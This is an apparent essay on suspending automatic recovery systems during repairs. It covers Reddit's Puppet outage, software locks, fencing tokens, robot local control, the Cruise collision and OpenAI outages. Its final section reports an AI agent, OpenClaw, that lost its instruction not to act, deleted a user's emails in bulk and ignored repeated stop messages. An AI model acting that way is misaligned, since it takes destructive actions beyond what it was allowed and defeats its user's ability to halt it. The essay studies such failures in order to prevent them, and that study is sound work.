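1. Before planned work, the person doing it suspends recovery and records when the suspension should end.
2. During an incident, anyone on call may suspend recovery or stop a job without asking for approval. A monitoring program may do the same. Only a named person may allow the system to start again.
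3. When an alert reports a crossed security boundary, or recovery that keeps reversing its own actions, the person on call has 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. It is false only if the activity did not happen or the job's written plan allowed it. Otherwise, they stop the job or suspend the recovery function.
4. Software suspends removals and replacements at once if it has taken the same machine out of service three times in ten minutes, if it is about to remove more than a fifth of a service's capacity, or if new machines can't start.
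5. If nobody answers an alert within ten minutes, software stops any job that can stop without harm. A service that people depend on keeps running, but software may not remove any more of its capacity.
6. Whoever stops a job blocks new launches and restarts first, then stops the running copies.
7. If the cause is a defect in the recovery software, the suspension covers every place where that software runs.

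The second clause makes stopping easier than starting because starting by mistake can do more harm. A needless pause wastes some hours of computing, whereas OpenAI's resumption on July 7 came four days before the break-in began. The conditions the named person should check apply to the return to automatic operation.

Under the third clause, AWS's engineers would have disabled failover by 7:22 a.m., 2 hours 14 minutes earlier than they did but still 18 minutes after the first Lambda machines disappeared. Under the fourth clause, they might have disabled it in time, since equipment was already going in and out of service, but AWS has not published how often any one machine did so.

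The rule was drawn from two incidents and may not fit others, so before adopting it, a team should apply it to a few months of its own past alerts and count how many healthy jobs it would have stopped. If the count is high, the team can loosen the limits in the fourth clause or change the stops in the fifth clause to pauses, so that jobs can resume.

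## Locking the mode and checking that it holds

A rule about who may restart a system does not bind programs, which can end a suspension that nobody meant to lift. This brought down the discussion site Reddit on August 11, 2016.

### How Puppet undid Reddit's suspension

Reddit ran on servers rented from AWS, and its engineers were moving the last of them to a private network. An autoscaler added and removed servers as traffic changed and replaced those that failed. A small program on each server registered it in ZooKeeper, a store of shared information, and the autoscaler used these entries to tell which servers were healthy. ZooKeeper had to move too. Williams (2017), in *Reddit’s Architecture*, sets out the plan:

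1. Start a new ZooKeeper cluster in the private network.
2. Stop the autoscaler.
3. Make every server register in the new cluster.
4. Make the autoscaler read the new cluster.
5. Restart the autoscaler.

The engineers suspended the autoscaler at the right moment, before any server had moved. But they stopped it by hand, and Reddit also used Puppet, a configuration manager that keeps machines in line with recorded settings. Williams explains in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, a recording of the same talk, that about a third of the servers had moved when Puppet made its half-hourly run and restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, which no longer had entries for the moved servers, so it treated them as dead and terminated them. This took 16 seconds, according to Reddit's announcement, as quoted in *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*.

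The site was down for an hour and a half. It was slow for another hour and a half because the autoscaler had also terminated cache servers, which hold copies of frequently requested data in memory. Their replacements started empty, which sent the databases far more requests than they could handle, so the engineers had to refill the caches gradually.

Accounts of the outage disagree on some points. The Register (2016) reported that Reddit had switched off ZooKeeper itself and that the package manager had switched it back on. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an extract from a book on software reliability, puts the loss at nearly every server. Williams led Reddit's infrastructure team, and his account matches the announcement, so it is the better guide. (*Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* dates the outage to 2017, but The Register covered it in August 2016.)

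Puppet runs every half hour, so this mistake is easy to miss in shorter jobs. If someone stops a service at a random moment, Puppet restarts it after 15 minutes on average and about 30 at most. A ten-minute job therefore has a two in three chance of finishing before the restart, and after several such jobs a team may conclude that stopping the service is enough.

Williams suggested that if the engineers had also put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, Puppet's restart would have done nothing. Reddit also designed its next autoscaler to refuse to act on too many servers at once. Such a limit doesn't replace a lock, but it gives people time to react when a lock fails. Williams says only that "hundreds" of servers were terminated, but if there were 300, a limit of ten a minute would have stretched the terminations from 16 seconds to half an hour. The limit should also cover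 starting servers because, as O'Reilly points out, a scheduler that starts far too many can run up an enormous bill.

### Software locks from weakest to strongest

Software locks differ mainly in what they depend on to hold. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes the advisory locks provided by Google's Chubby, a service that programs use to coordinate with each other. According to *Google Chubby Lock Service* (Nakata, 2021), holding an advisory lock on a file does not prevent other programs from using the file. The lock works only if every program checks it first, which makes it closer to a tag than to a padlock. Many maintenance modes are also advisory.

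| Lock | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flag that the controller reads | The controller checks the flag and obeys it | A restart or another program clears the flag |
| Local lock file or masked service | Software on that machine | Any program with administrator rights removes it |
| Rule that a separate component enforces | A component the controller can't change | The controller acts by another route |
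| Revoked credentials | The service that checks the credentials | The controller has spare credentials or can issue new ones |
| Network or power cut | A gap that no program can close | Another copy of the controller runs elsewhere |

Pacemaker's maintenance mode is a flag that an administrator can set for a whole cluster with `pcs property set maintenance-mode=true`, a command listed in Red Hat's *What is the difference between standby and maintenance mode in pacemaker cluster*. For suspending recovery of a single service, Red Hat gives `pcs resource unmanage` followed by the service's name. The similar-looking `pcs node standby` makes the cluster move every service off a machine, so it is the wrong command for keeping services in place.

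A maintenance flag can disappear when the program that reads it restarts. ClusterLabs warns that if an administrator uses a temporary attribute to put a single machine in maintenance mode, stopping Pacemaker on that machine erases the attribute, and the cluster will probably fence the machine. A permanent attribute survives, but Pacemaker loses its record of what was running there and may start the same services elsewhere. An administrator who uses the mode to update Pacemaker could cause either problem by restarting it. The warning covers only the single-machine setting, so the cluster-wide flag is probably safer for this work.

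Puppet uses a local lock file. Puppet gives the command, to which the user adds a message:

`sudo puppet agent --disable "ZooKeeper move, Lee, until 16:00"`

The "agent" here is Puppet's program on each machine, not a language model. According to Puppet's *Man Page* (2026), the agent makes no changes to the machine until someone removes the lock file. If Reddit's engineers had run this command on the autoscaler's machine before stopping the autoscaler, Puppet would have left it off.

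systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, can mask a service. The command `sudo systemctl mask --now`, followed by the service's name, stops the service and links its definition to an empty file, so later attempts to start it fail. The manual, *systemctl(1)*, lists some exceptions. Masking typically doesn't work for services that a company has written itself, because their definitions already occupy the place where systemd would put the link. An engineer who overlooks the error message has no lock. Adding `--runtime` makes the mask last only until the next reboot, which is risky where automatic repair may reboot the machine.

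Another program can also remove a mask. In December 2018, an engineer at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, masked a database service and then ran Puppet, a configuration manager, which started the service anyway. According to the engineer's report, *puppet (systemd::service) attempts to start manually masked units*, Puppet had apparently respected such masks before. Puppet's code, reproduced in Debian's *File*, deliberately removes any mask before starting a service. Wikimedia later closed the report as resolved. The general remedy is to suspend the configuration manager first, or to record the mask in its settings.

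A lock in a separate component, such as OpenAI's Control Room, holds even if the controller restarts or has wrong information. At Reddit, the equivalent would have been a program between the autoscaler and AWS that rejected every termination during the move. Such a lock covers only the requests that pass through it.

The autoscaler also needed AWS's permission to terminate servers, so revoking its credentials would have stopped it from doing so. Revocation doesn't always take effect at once, because programs may keep using access they obtained earlier until it expires. Losing credentials can also look like a fault, as when Redshift's automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. Revoking the controller's credentials is therefore safer than revoking those of the system under repair.

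It also matters which machine is disconnected from the network. Disconnecting the autoscaler's machine would have kept Reddit's autoscaler from terminating anything, while disconnecting the servers the engineers were working on would have made those servers look dead to any autoscaler still running. Where a restart could injure someone, only cutting the power comes close to the isolation that OSHA requires.

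Stronger locks usually disrupt more, so two weaker ones may suit a routine repair. Two locks provide double protection only if no single program can remove both. Williams's exit command might not have met this condition. If Puppet managed the autoscaler's script, it could have restored the original version and then started it.

### One lock for each worker

Puppet's lock has no owner, so the command `sudo puppet agent --enable` removes the lock file no matter who created it. If two engineers are working on a machine, the first to finish can re-enable Puppet while the other is still working.

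Wikimedia's own scripts add some protection. They require a reason for each lock and re-enable Puppet only if the user gives the same reason again, according to *Source code for spicerack.puppet*. If Ana locks a machine to change a disk and Ben then locks it to edit a database, Ben can't release Ana's lock by accident. But the scripts keep only the first reason, so when Ana finishes, Puppet resumes while Ben is still editing.

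Protecting both of them takes a separate hold for each worker, as in group lockout. For the data-cleaning agent, the list of holds might look like this:

| Holder | Reason | Covers | Expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Correcting dates by hand | Every account that writes to the table | Tomorrow, 10:00 |
| Ben | Fixing the cleaning script | The agent and its Slurm jobs | Today, 18:00 |
| The repair itself | Table only partly corrected | Every account that writes to the table | When all dates pass a check |

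When Ben removes his hold at 18:00, nothing restarts, because two holds remain. Recovery software and agents should use accounts that can read the list of holds but not change it.

The reason matters to whoever finds the lock later. An engineer at Wikimedia once found Puppet disabled on a machine with the message "reason not specified" and had to ask a colleague why. The colleague had disabled it while fixing a service by hand, because a Puppet run might have overwritten the fix. Puppet's *Module*, a reference page for programmers, describes the lock file as readable by outside tools, so a monitoring page can list every locked machine with its reason. Wikimedia's scripts can also check a group of machines and list those where Puppet is still enabled, which catches any machine the original command missed.

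### Locks that expire and locks that do not

A lock with no expiry stays in place if its holder forgets it or leaves the company. Until someone notices, crashed jobs stay down and Puppet delivers no changes, including security fixes. Kleppmann (2016) likewise recommends expiry for locks between programs, because a crashed program could otherwise hold a lock forever.

An expiring lock, often called a lease, can fail in the opposite way, by ending before the work is finished. If the lock on a training job ends at 4:00 p.m. but the engineer needs until 4:20, the scheduler may restart the job at 4:00 with only one of the two files saved.

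Programs can overrun their leases without any sign of trouble. In Kleppmann's example, a program takes a lock and then freezes while its language runtime frees memory. Such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes. The lock expires, and a second program takes it and changes a file. The first program then resumes and overwrites the change. Network delays can have the same effect, and Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late. A clock that jumps forward can also end a lease early, even if the holder is on time.

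Chubby reduces this danger by making other programs wait before taking a lock whose holder has crashed or become unreachable. According to Nakata, they can take it immediately only if the holder released it normally. The wait gives delayed commands time to arrive, although no fixed period is certain to be long enough.

Kleppmann separates locks that prevent wasted effort from locks that prevent corrupted data, and the distinction also helps with maintenance. If an early restart would waste a few hours of computing, the lock can expire after warning its holder. Pacemaker can do something close to this with rules that apply its modes at set times, according to ClusterLabs. If an early restart could destroy data, the system should call the holder at the expected end time and keep the lock in place. A timer should never release the lock if someone could be hurt.

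### Fencing tokens stop commands that are already on their way

A lock can't recall a command that a program has already sent. The data-cleaning agent might send a write just before the engineer locks it, and the write might wait in a queue and arrive after the engineer has corrected the row. Checking the lock just before each write doesn't solve this, because the agent can freeze between the check and the write.

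A fencing token is a number that lets the database recognise and refuse the late write. The lock service issues a higher number each time someone takes the lock, and every command carries the number its sender received. In Kleppmann's example:

1. Program A takes the lock with token 33 and freezes. Its lock expires.
2. Program B takes the lock with token 34 and writes a file. The storage system records that it has seen 34.
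3. Program A resumes and sends its write with token 33. The storage system refuses it, because 33 is lower than 34.

An engineer who takes over a table from an agent can use the same scheme, but should make a harmless write with the new token immediately after taking the lock. The storage system in the example starts rejecting token 33 only after it receives a write with token 34. If the engineer takes the lock and spends an hour reading before changing anything, a late write with token 33 will still be accepted during that hour.

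A similar check might have prevented the DNS failure at AWS in October 2025, when a delayed program overwrote a newer plan with an older one. If the DNS records had carried a plan number and the storage system had compared numbers at every write, it would have rejected the older plan.

Tokens work only where the resource checks them. A company can add the check to its own database but not to another company's email service, so a queued email may still go out. The lock service must also issue tokens whose numbers always rise. Kleppmann says ZooKeeper's version numbers meet this requirement, but Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, has no such number. He advises against Redlock where a failed lock would corrupt data. Redis's creator published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann stood by his conclusion. The etcd data store comes with two small programs that reproduce an expired lease and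 the refusal of its late write.

### Provoking recovery on purpose

Reading a lock back shows only that it is set. To test it, an engineer has to cause the condition that normally triggers recovery and confirm that no automatic process responds, much as a technician presses the start button on an isolated machine.

Reddit's engineers could have done this with `puppet agent --test`, which runs Puppet once, immediately, and prints what it changes. If they had run it after stopping the autoscaler and before moving the first server, they would have seen Puppet start the autoscaler again. The restart should have done no damage, because every server still had its entry in the old ZooKeeper cluster. When a lock file is in place, Puppet instead prints that it is skipping the run and gives the recorded reason.

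A test of this kind has five steps:

1. On a test copy without the lock, trigger recovery and time how long it takes. If nothing happens, the trigger is wrong, and a quiet result later would mean nothing.
2. Lock the real system and read the lock back on every machine. If the lock is missing on one machine in ten, testing a single machine chosen at random will find the gap only one time in ten.
3. Trigger recovery again, using something harmless that the same lock covers.
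4. Watch for longer than the delay from step 1 and longer than the loop's longest interval.
5. Repeat this for every loop in the inventory before starting the repair.

For the data-cleaning agent, the triggers might be these:

| Loop | Harmless trigger | How long to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Stop a test program that the same suspension covers | More than 300 seconds |
| Temporal | Make an unimportant step in the paused workflow fail | More than 100 seconds |
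| Slurm | Free a machine while a held test job is waiting for one | Until Slurm has started another job on it |
| Argo CD | Change an unimportant live setting by hand | Several times the delay measured without the lock |
| Timed jobs | Give a test job a start time one minute away | A few minutes past the start time |
| Repair agent | Make several test imports fail | No length is enough, so revoke its access as well |

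Pausing one Temporal workflow has no effect on another, so a separate workflow would be a poor test of the pause. The Slurm test needs a second job, since a machine may stay idle just because Slurm hasn't checked its queue yet.

### Why silence may prove little

It is tempting to skip the trigger and simply watch the system for a minute. Suppose a loop acts at a fixed interval and the engineer starts watching at a random moment. If the watch is shorter than the interval, the chance of seeing nothing even though the loop is active is

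chance of missing it = 1 − (length of watch ÷ interval)

| Loop at its longest interval | Interval | Chance that a 60-second watch misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 100 seconds | 40% |
| Kubernetes | 300 seconds | 80% |
| Puppet | 30 minutes | 97% |

Watching for exactly one interval may still not be long enough, since an attempt can take a while to produce a visible effect. The engineer should add the delay measured on the test copy to the watching time.

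Some loops have no fixed interval because they respond to random events, such as hardware faults. If the events are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is

chance of silence = e^(−length of watch ÷ average gap)

If an active loop produces one event every 10 minutes on average, the chance of seeing none during a 30-minute watch is e^(−3), or about 5%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a 46-minute watch.

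The chance that the loop is still active depends on how likely the lock was to fail in the first place, as well as on the 5%. If one lock in five fails, a quiet half-hour lowers the chance that this one has failed from 20% to about 1.2%. An engineer who has never tested the lock has little basis for estimating how often it fails.

When automatic recoveries are rare, waiting to see whether one occurs is an impractical way to check that the mode holds. Reflection AI's training job recovered about five times a day, or once every 4.8 hours on average. At that rate, an engineer would have to wait more than 14 hours before the chance of seeing no recoveries with automatic recovery still on fell to 5%, and most repairs take far less time. Causing a failure on purpose gives an answer in minutes.

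Some maintenance modes, including GitLab's, stop new alerts, so a lack of alerts may not mean that automatic retries and recovery have stopped. Process start times and the affected database's logs are better places to check.

### Drills and measures

Williams recommended peer-reviewed checklists for complex procedures like Reddit's move, and a drill can reveal steps the reviewers missed. In the drill, one group locks a test copy of the system and begins a mock repair. Without warning, a second group tries to break the lock, for example by running the configuration manager, rebooting a machine or restarting the controller. Someone also asks a new colleague to release a lock whose holder can't be reached, to see whether they follow the procedure or just delete the record.

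The time until quiet runs from the order to suspend until the last automatic action. The team should measure it from the system's logs, because a command can return long before the last attempt ends. They should record it for each loop, since work can't safely begin until the slowest one is quiet. They should also record separately how long people take to decide. At OpenAI in July 2026, 5 hours 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops, and faster software would not have shortened whatever part of that time people spent deciding.

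An unwanted action is any start, retry or removal that the lock should have prevented. Even one means the lock failed, and the team should find the loop that caused it and add it to the inventory. The total is a weaker measure of the lock's quality, because one missed restart at Reddit led to hundreds of terminations.

A team needs to run many drills without an unwanted action before the results are good evidence that the lock works. A lock that failed a quarter of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. Changes to the recovery software also make old results less relevant, so the team should repeat the drill after each major change.

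Overdue locks are those still in place after their expected end. A weekly list of them, with each holder's name and the lock's age, is usually enough, as long as someone contacts the holders instead of deleting the locks. An empty list may only mean that people are doing repairs without locking anything, so the team should compare the number of locks with the number of repairs.

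## Giving control to the person at the machine

The locks described so far protect a repair from programs that respect them or can't remove them. A technician with an arm inside a machine needs a stronger guarantee about who can start it. Under local control, only the person at the machine can start it, and remote commands have no effect. This is stronger protection than the tags electrical crews hang on remote controls, which work only if other people comply with them.

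### How a technician takes over a robot

Technicians program many industrial robots by moving the arm from point to point and recording each position. They use a teach pendant, a hand-held control panel, and often stand inside the fence that normally keeps people away. The robot needs power for this, so they can't lock it out. They rely instead on protections specified in ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. ISO published the third edition of its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), in February of that year.

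1. The technician turns a selector from automatic to manual. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American standards institute, explains that the selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, and that each position should allow only one mode. The technician takes the key along.
2. The robot now moves slowly. The standard caps reduced speed at 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety. If the technician needs a second to react, the arm travels at most 25 centimetres in that time. At a working speed of two metres per second, it would travel two metres.
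3. The technician holds an enabling device, a switch with three positions, usually built into the pendant. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may do either. The switch only permits motion, so the technician must also press a button to move the arm.
4. While the pendant is in control, no other source may start the robot or change the mode. The standard calls this a single point of control. It covers the computer that runs the production line as well as a colleague at a desk.

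These functions also have to be reliable. On a scale from a to e, IBF Solutions lists a default performance level of d for the enabling function and for reduced speed. Level d corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The default for the emergency stop is c, one level lower. None of the software maintenance modes described earlier has a comparable figure.

The standard also allows a high-speed manual mode, which technicians may need to check a program at its working speed. This mode leaves them little time to react, so they should use it only for that check, preferably from outside the arm's reach.

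Local control suits work that needs a powered robot, such as teaching it a position. It does not replace lockout, because the pendant and the enabling device are part of the control circuit. Replacing the gripper, for example, still requires lockout.

### A robot that restarted in Alabama

In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a maker of car parts in Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, entered a robot station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. OSHA found that the robot had restarted abruptly and crushed her. She died of her injuries.

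OSHA cited the company for failing to use procedures that would have kept the machinery from starting during servicing. In 2020, Ajin pleaded guilty to causing her death by wilfully violating the lockout rule.

Clearing a fault can itself restart a robot, as it did with the warehouse robot whose sensor was covered. Yet clearing a sensor can seem too small a job for a lockout to the people on a stopped line, particularly when they are behind schedule. In the warehouse case, personal locks on the power supply would have prevented the restart. Manual mode with the key removed would have been a weaker safeguard, but it should also have blocked an automatic restart.

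### Starting and mode selection in EU law

The lockable selector will also be a legal requirement for many machines sold in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose (Annex III, section 1.2.3). The same applies to a restart after a stop, whatever caused the stop.

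The annex makes an exception for automatic operation, where a machine may restart without anyone's action provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer has to make sure that the restart is safe, which is hard if the machine can't detect whether a person is within reach.

Under section 1.2.5, the selected mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop. If the modes need different protective measures, the machine must have a selector that locks in each position. Manufacturers may instead restrict functions to certain operators by other means, such as access codes.

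When work requires a machine to run with a guard open or a protective device switched off, the selector must meet four conditions at once. These conditions can be adapted well to a computer cluster, although the regulation doesn't apply them to one.

| Condition in Annex III | On a robot | For a training job under repair |
|---|---|---|
| All other modes are disabled | The production line can't restart the arm | Schedulers and agents can't start the job |
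| Dangerous functions run only while someone holds a control | The arm stops if the technician lets go | A test run ends when the engineer's session closes |
| Dangerous functions run only at reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences | The arm moves slowly, and no other machine joins in | The test uses copied data and triggers no later steps |
| Nothing dangerous can start through the sensors, on purpose or by accident | Clearing a blocked sensor moves nothing | A passed health check or a new file starts nothing |

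The last condition describes the kind of work Elsea and her colleagues were doing. It also differs most from how ordinary recovery software works, since that software is designed to act on sensor readings. An engineer who leaves health checks running for information should make sure that no program can start anything in response to them.

If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe. Operators must also be able to control the parts they are working on from the place where they adjust them. Under section 1.2.6, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its power supply or network connection fails or returns. Much software, by contrast, resumes work as soon as the connection is back.

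The regulation applies from January 20, 2027. Until then the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force, with almost the same rules on starting and mode selection. In 2025 the Commission proposed amending several product laws, including the regulation, mainly to allow digital documents. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text before relying on the wording or the date.

### The Cruise collision

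Road vehicles have their own safety rules, but a driverless car can also restart by itself with a person in the way. A car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did this in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, after a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into its path. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a partly redacted review, which Cruise (2024) published with a law firm's report.

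| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car, which has just begun to brake, hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation makes the software order a stop |
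| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The pull-over was a recovery function. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the software was designed to reduce risk and disruption after a collision, in many cases by pulling out of traffic and in others by staying put. The choice depended on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

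According to Exponent, two errors led to the wrong choice. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light) detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over would have ended, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another place to stop.

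Exponent identifies the root cause of the second movement as the car mistaking the collision for a side impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, blames the design, which let the car move again without anyone's permission after hitting something. He argues that moving in this situation should have required at least an override from the remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

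Koopman's diagnosis is more useful for other systems. Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it already had reason to assume it might have hit someone. The car could have stayed where it was without better sensors. Exponent itself writes that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating.

Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and reported that the updated software would have kept the car still on October 2. The update corrects a known misjudgement, but a rule that the car must wait for a person after any such impact would also cover misjudgements that nobody has foreseen.

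A stopped car blocks a lane while it waits. Earlier cases of stranded Cruise cars had drawn heavy criticism, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design. He still considers a brief wait justified. According to the law firm's report, the accident was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise's driving. Impacts with other objects would add to the number of waits, but a few blocked lanes seem a minor drawback if waiting prevents another accident like this one.

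Cruise paid for both investigations, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible. The speeds and distances do not favour Cruise, so any such bias gives little reason to doubt them, but it is a reason to be more cautious about Exponent's view that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

### What emergency crews can do in California

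Emergency responders reached the Cruise car about eight minutes after the impact. Through the car's communication link, they asked the remote staff, contractors in Arizona perhaps 700 miles away, to keep it in place while they freed the pedestrian. The car had already moved once by itself, and the responders had to rely on people they could not see to keep it still.

California has since given responders more direct control. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on April 28, 2026, that require manufacturers to give responders access to a manual override and a two-way link answered within 30 seconds. Manufacturers must also update their instructions for responders every year. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that these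 instructions must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road, and that manufacturers must support responders' training. The emergency response provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

A crew can therefore hold a car by asking the remote staff to immobilise it or by taking it out of automatic operation themselves. The way to take a car out of automatic operation differs between models, so crews have to learn it from each manufacturer's instructions. California's earlier rules required manufacturers to explain how to switch off the autonomous mode, where that was possible, and how to make sure it was off.

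Before reaching under a car, a crew would do well to contact the remote staff, use the override, and then chock the wheels. The remote staff may know whether the car is about to move, but the link to them can fail. The override still works in that case, and the chocks protect the crew if the software fails.

The 30-second limit would have come too late for the Cruise pedestrian, because the car's second movement lasted only seven seconds. A fast answer helps release a waiting car, but it can't replace a rule that the car stays still after a collision.

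Another of the new rules could work against a crew. Local emergency officials can declare a zone closed to driverless cars, and manufacturers must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. A car with someone trapped under it may well be inside such a zone. The DMV's announcement does not specify whether an order to leave or a hold at the scene takes precedence. Under the principle in ISO 10218 and Annex III, the hold would take precedence, and manufacturers should build their cars that way so that an order intended to help the rescue does not start the car.

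### A console that works when the network doesn't

Servers rarely injure anyone, but the people repairing them also need controls that still work during a failure. OpenAI's engineers lost theirs on December 11, 2024, during an outage that affected all of the company's services.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* attributes the failure to a new service for collecting measurements, which the company rolled out that afternoon. OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, each with a control plane that administers the cluster and a data plane that does the work for users. The new service's settings made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request used more resources in larger clusters. The control plane collapsed in most of the large clusters.

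The data plane should have kept running without the control plane. But OpenAI's programs found each other through DNS, which depended on the control plane. Stored DNS answers kept them working for about 20 minutes, which hid the problem while the rollout continued. An earlier test on a staging cluster had shown nothing wrong because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

The engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., three minutes after the first alerts. They knew they had to remove the new service, but this required the control plane, which the overload prevented them from accessing. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m., 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last at 7:38 p.m.

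The engineers tried to regain access in three ways at the same time: making the clusters smaller, adding capacity to the control plane, and blocking network access to its administrative interface. The third resembles local control, since it blocked requests from thousands of machines so that the control plane could recover and the engineers' own commands could get through.

An outage like this also disables many maintenance modes. Engineers pause Kubernetes controllers through the control plane, so they can't set the pause when it is unreachable. Meanwhile, the kubelet, a Kubernetes program that runs on each machine, can keep restarting crashed containers. Someone repairing a machine may then be unable to suspend these restarts unless they can log in to the machine and stop the kubelet there.

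OpenAI promised "break-glass mechanisms", or emergency access routes, to let its engineers reach the control plane in any circumstances. The company did not describe their design, but data centres have long had suitable hardware. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that can show the server's screen, accept keystrokes and turn the power on or off, even when the main operating system has crashed. It usually has its own network port.

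That helps only if the whole route is independent of the system under repair:

- The management controllers need a network that does not share switches or settings with the production network.
- Engineers need a list of numerical addresses, because DNS may be down.
- The login must not depend on a service that runs on the failed cluster, so the team needs emergency accounts with their credentials stored elsewhere.
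- The commands for suspending each recovery loop should be on that route too, ready to run on many machines, because nobody can type them into thousands of consoles.

A team can test local control by blocking one engineer's access to the production network and asking them to stop a harmless test job. If the engineer gets stuck at the login page, the team has found a dependency that would also block engineers in an outage.

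Automatic repair software may also restore power through a management controller, so a technician should unplug every power cable before opening a server.

### Remote help and the wrong person nearby

Local control has two drawbacks. It can cut off people elsewhere who know more about the system, and it gives power to whoever happens to be standing next to the machine.

Remote staff can be well informed. One of Cruise's remote staff saw the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and heard the bumps, according to the law firm's report. A robot's manufacturer may recognise a fault that the technician on site has never seen. Excluding these people entirely would make some repairs slower and more dangerous.

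Local control only has to take away their power to start things. They can keep the camera pictures, the logs, the voice link and, in most cases, the power to stop the machine.

| Action | Person at the machine | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| See sensor data and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the machine | Yes, without identification | Yes |
| Start or move it | Yes, with a key or code | No |
| End local control | Yes, with the same key or code | No |

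A remote stop can be harmful. If a robot arm has pinned someone, the person beside it may need to move it a few centimetres, and a remote stop would prevent that. Remote staff should therefore speak to the person on site before stopping the arm, if there is time.

Distance can also make remote control fail when it is needed. A user of the AI agent OpenClaw had to run to her computer to stop the agent from deleting her email. But if nobody is near a server in an unstaffed building, the repair has to be remote. One named engineer can then hold the exclusive right to start the server through the independent console. That engineer has sole control of the machine but cannot see it, so this arrangement is unsuitable where somebody could be hurt.

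It is harder to protect the machine from people nearby. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. If any firefighter can find an override, so can a thief. Requiring a code protects the car but may delay a rescue, and if only remote staff can issue the code, nobody can use the override when the network is down.

The key that firefighters use in lifts is a workable compromise. In many American buildings, it puts a lift under the control of the person inside, and the lift then ignores calls from other floors. The key needs no network, and crews carry it because it fits many lifts. It is not very secure, since people can copy it, but that is tolerable if stopping the machine needs no key. A lost or copied key then matters only for starting and driving it.

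A program may also intrude on a robot or server. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes cybersecurity requirements. Section 1.1.9 of the EU regulation likewise requires that connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, does not create a hazard. Anyone who breaks into the controller can change a mode selector that exists only in software, which is an argument for a physical switch.

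Engineers should be just as suspicious of an emergency console, because it bypasses most of the protections around a server. If agents could reach a cluster's management network, as OpenAI's agents reached the package server in July 2026, they could switch machines on and off and undo a repair, and no lock in the operating system would stop them. Engineers should keep that network unreachable from any machine where agents run. They can also require a hardware key that someone has to touch at each login, which software alone can't do.

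## Suspending an agent that decides for itself when to retry

Kubernetes and Temporal retry on schedules that engineers can look up, but an agent's model decides whether and when to retry, and it may switch to another tool if something blocks the first. People usually tell an agent to wait by typing an instruction, which has an effect only while it is in the model's context.

A model reads its instructions from its context, the text it receives each time it runs, which has a maximum length. When a long session approaches that limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then replace the original text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits an order to wait, the agent carries on as if it had never received the order.

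### An inbox, a phone and a Mac mini

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, described how she lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and had access to her email. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes her screenshots, which give this sequence:

1. Yue told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.
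2. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Yue says the agent lost her original instruction in the process.
3. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. One comment in its commands reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old".
4. Yue sent four messages from her phone between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. The first asked what the agent was doing, and the other three told it to stop. It continued.
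5. She ran to the Mac mini. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she ended the deletions by killing all the processes on that computer.

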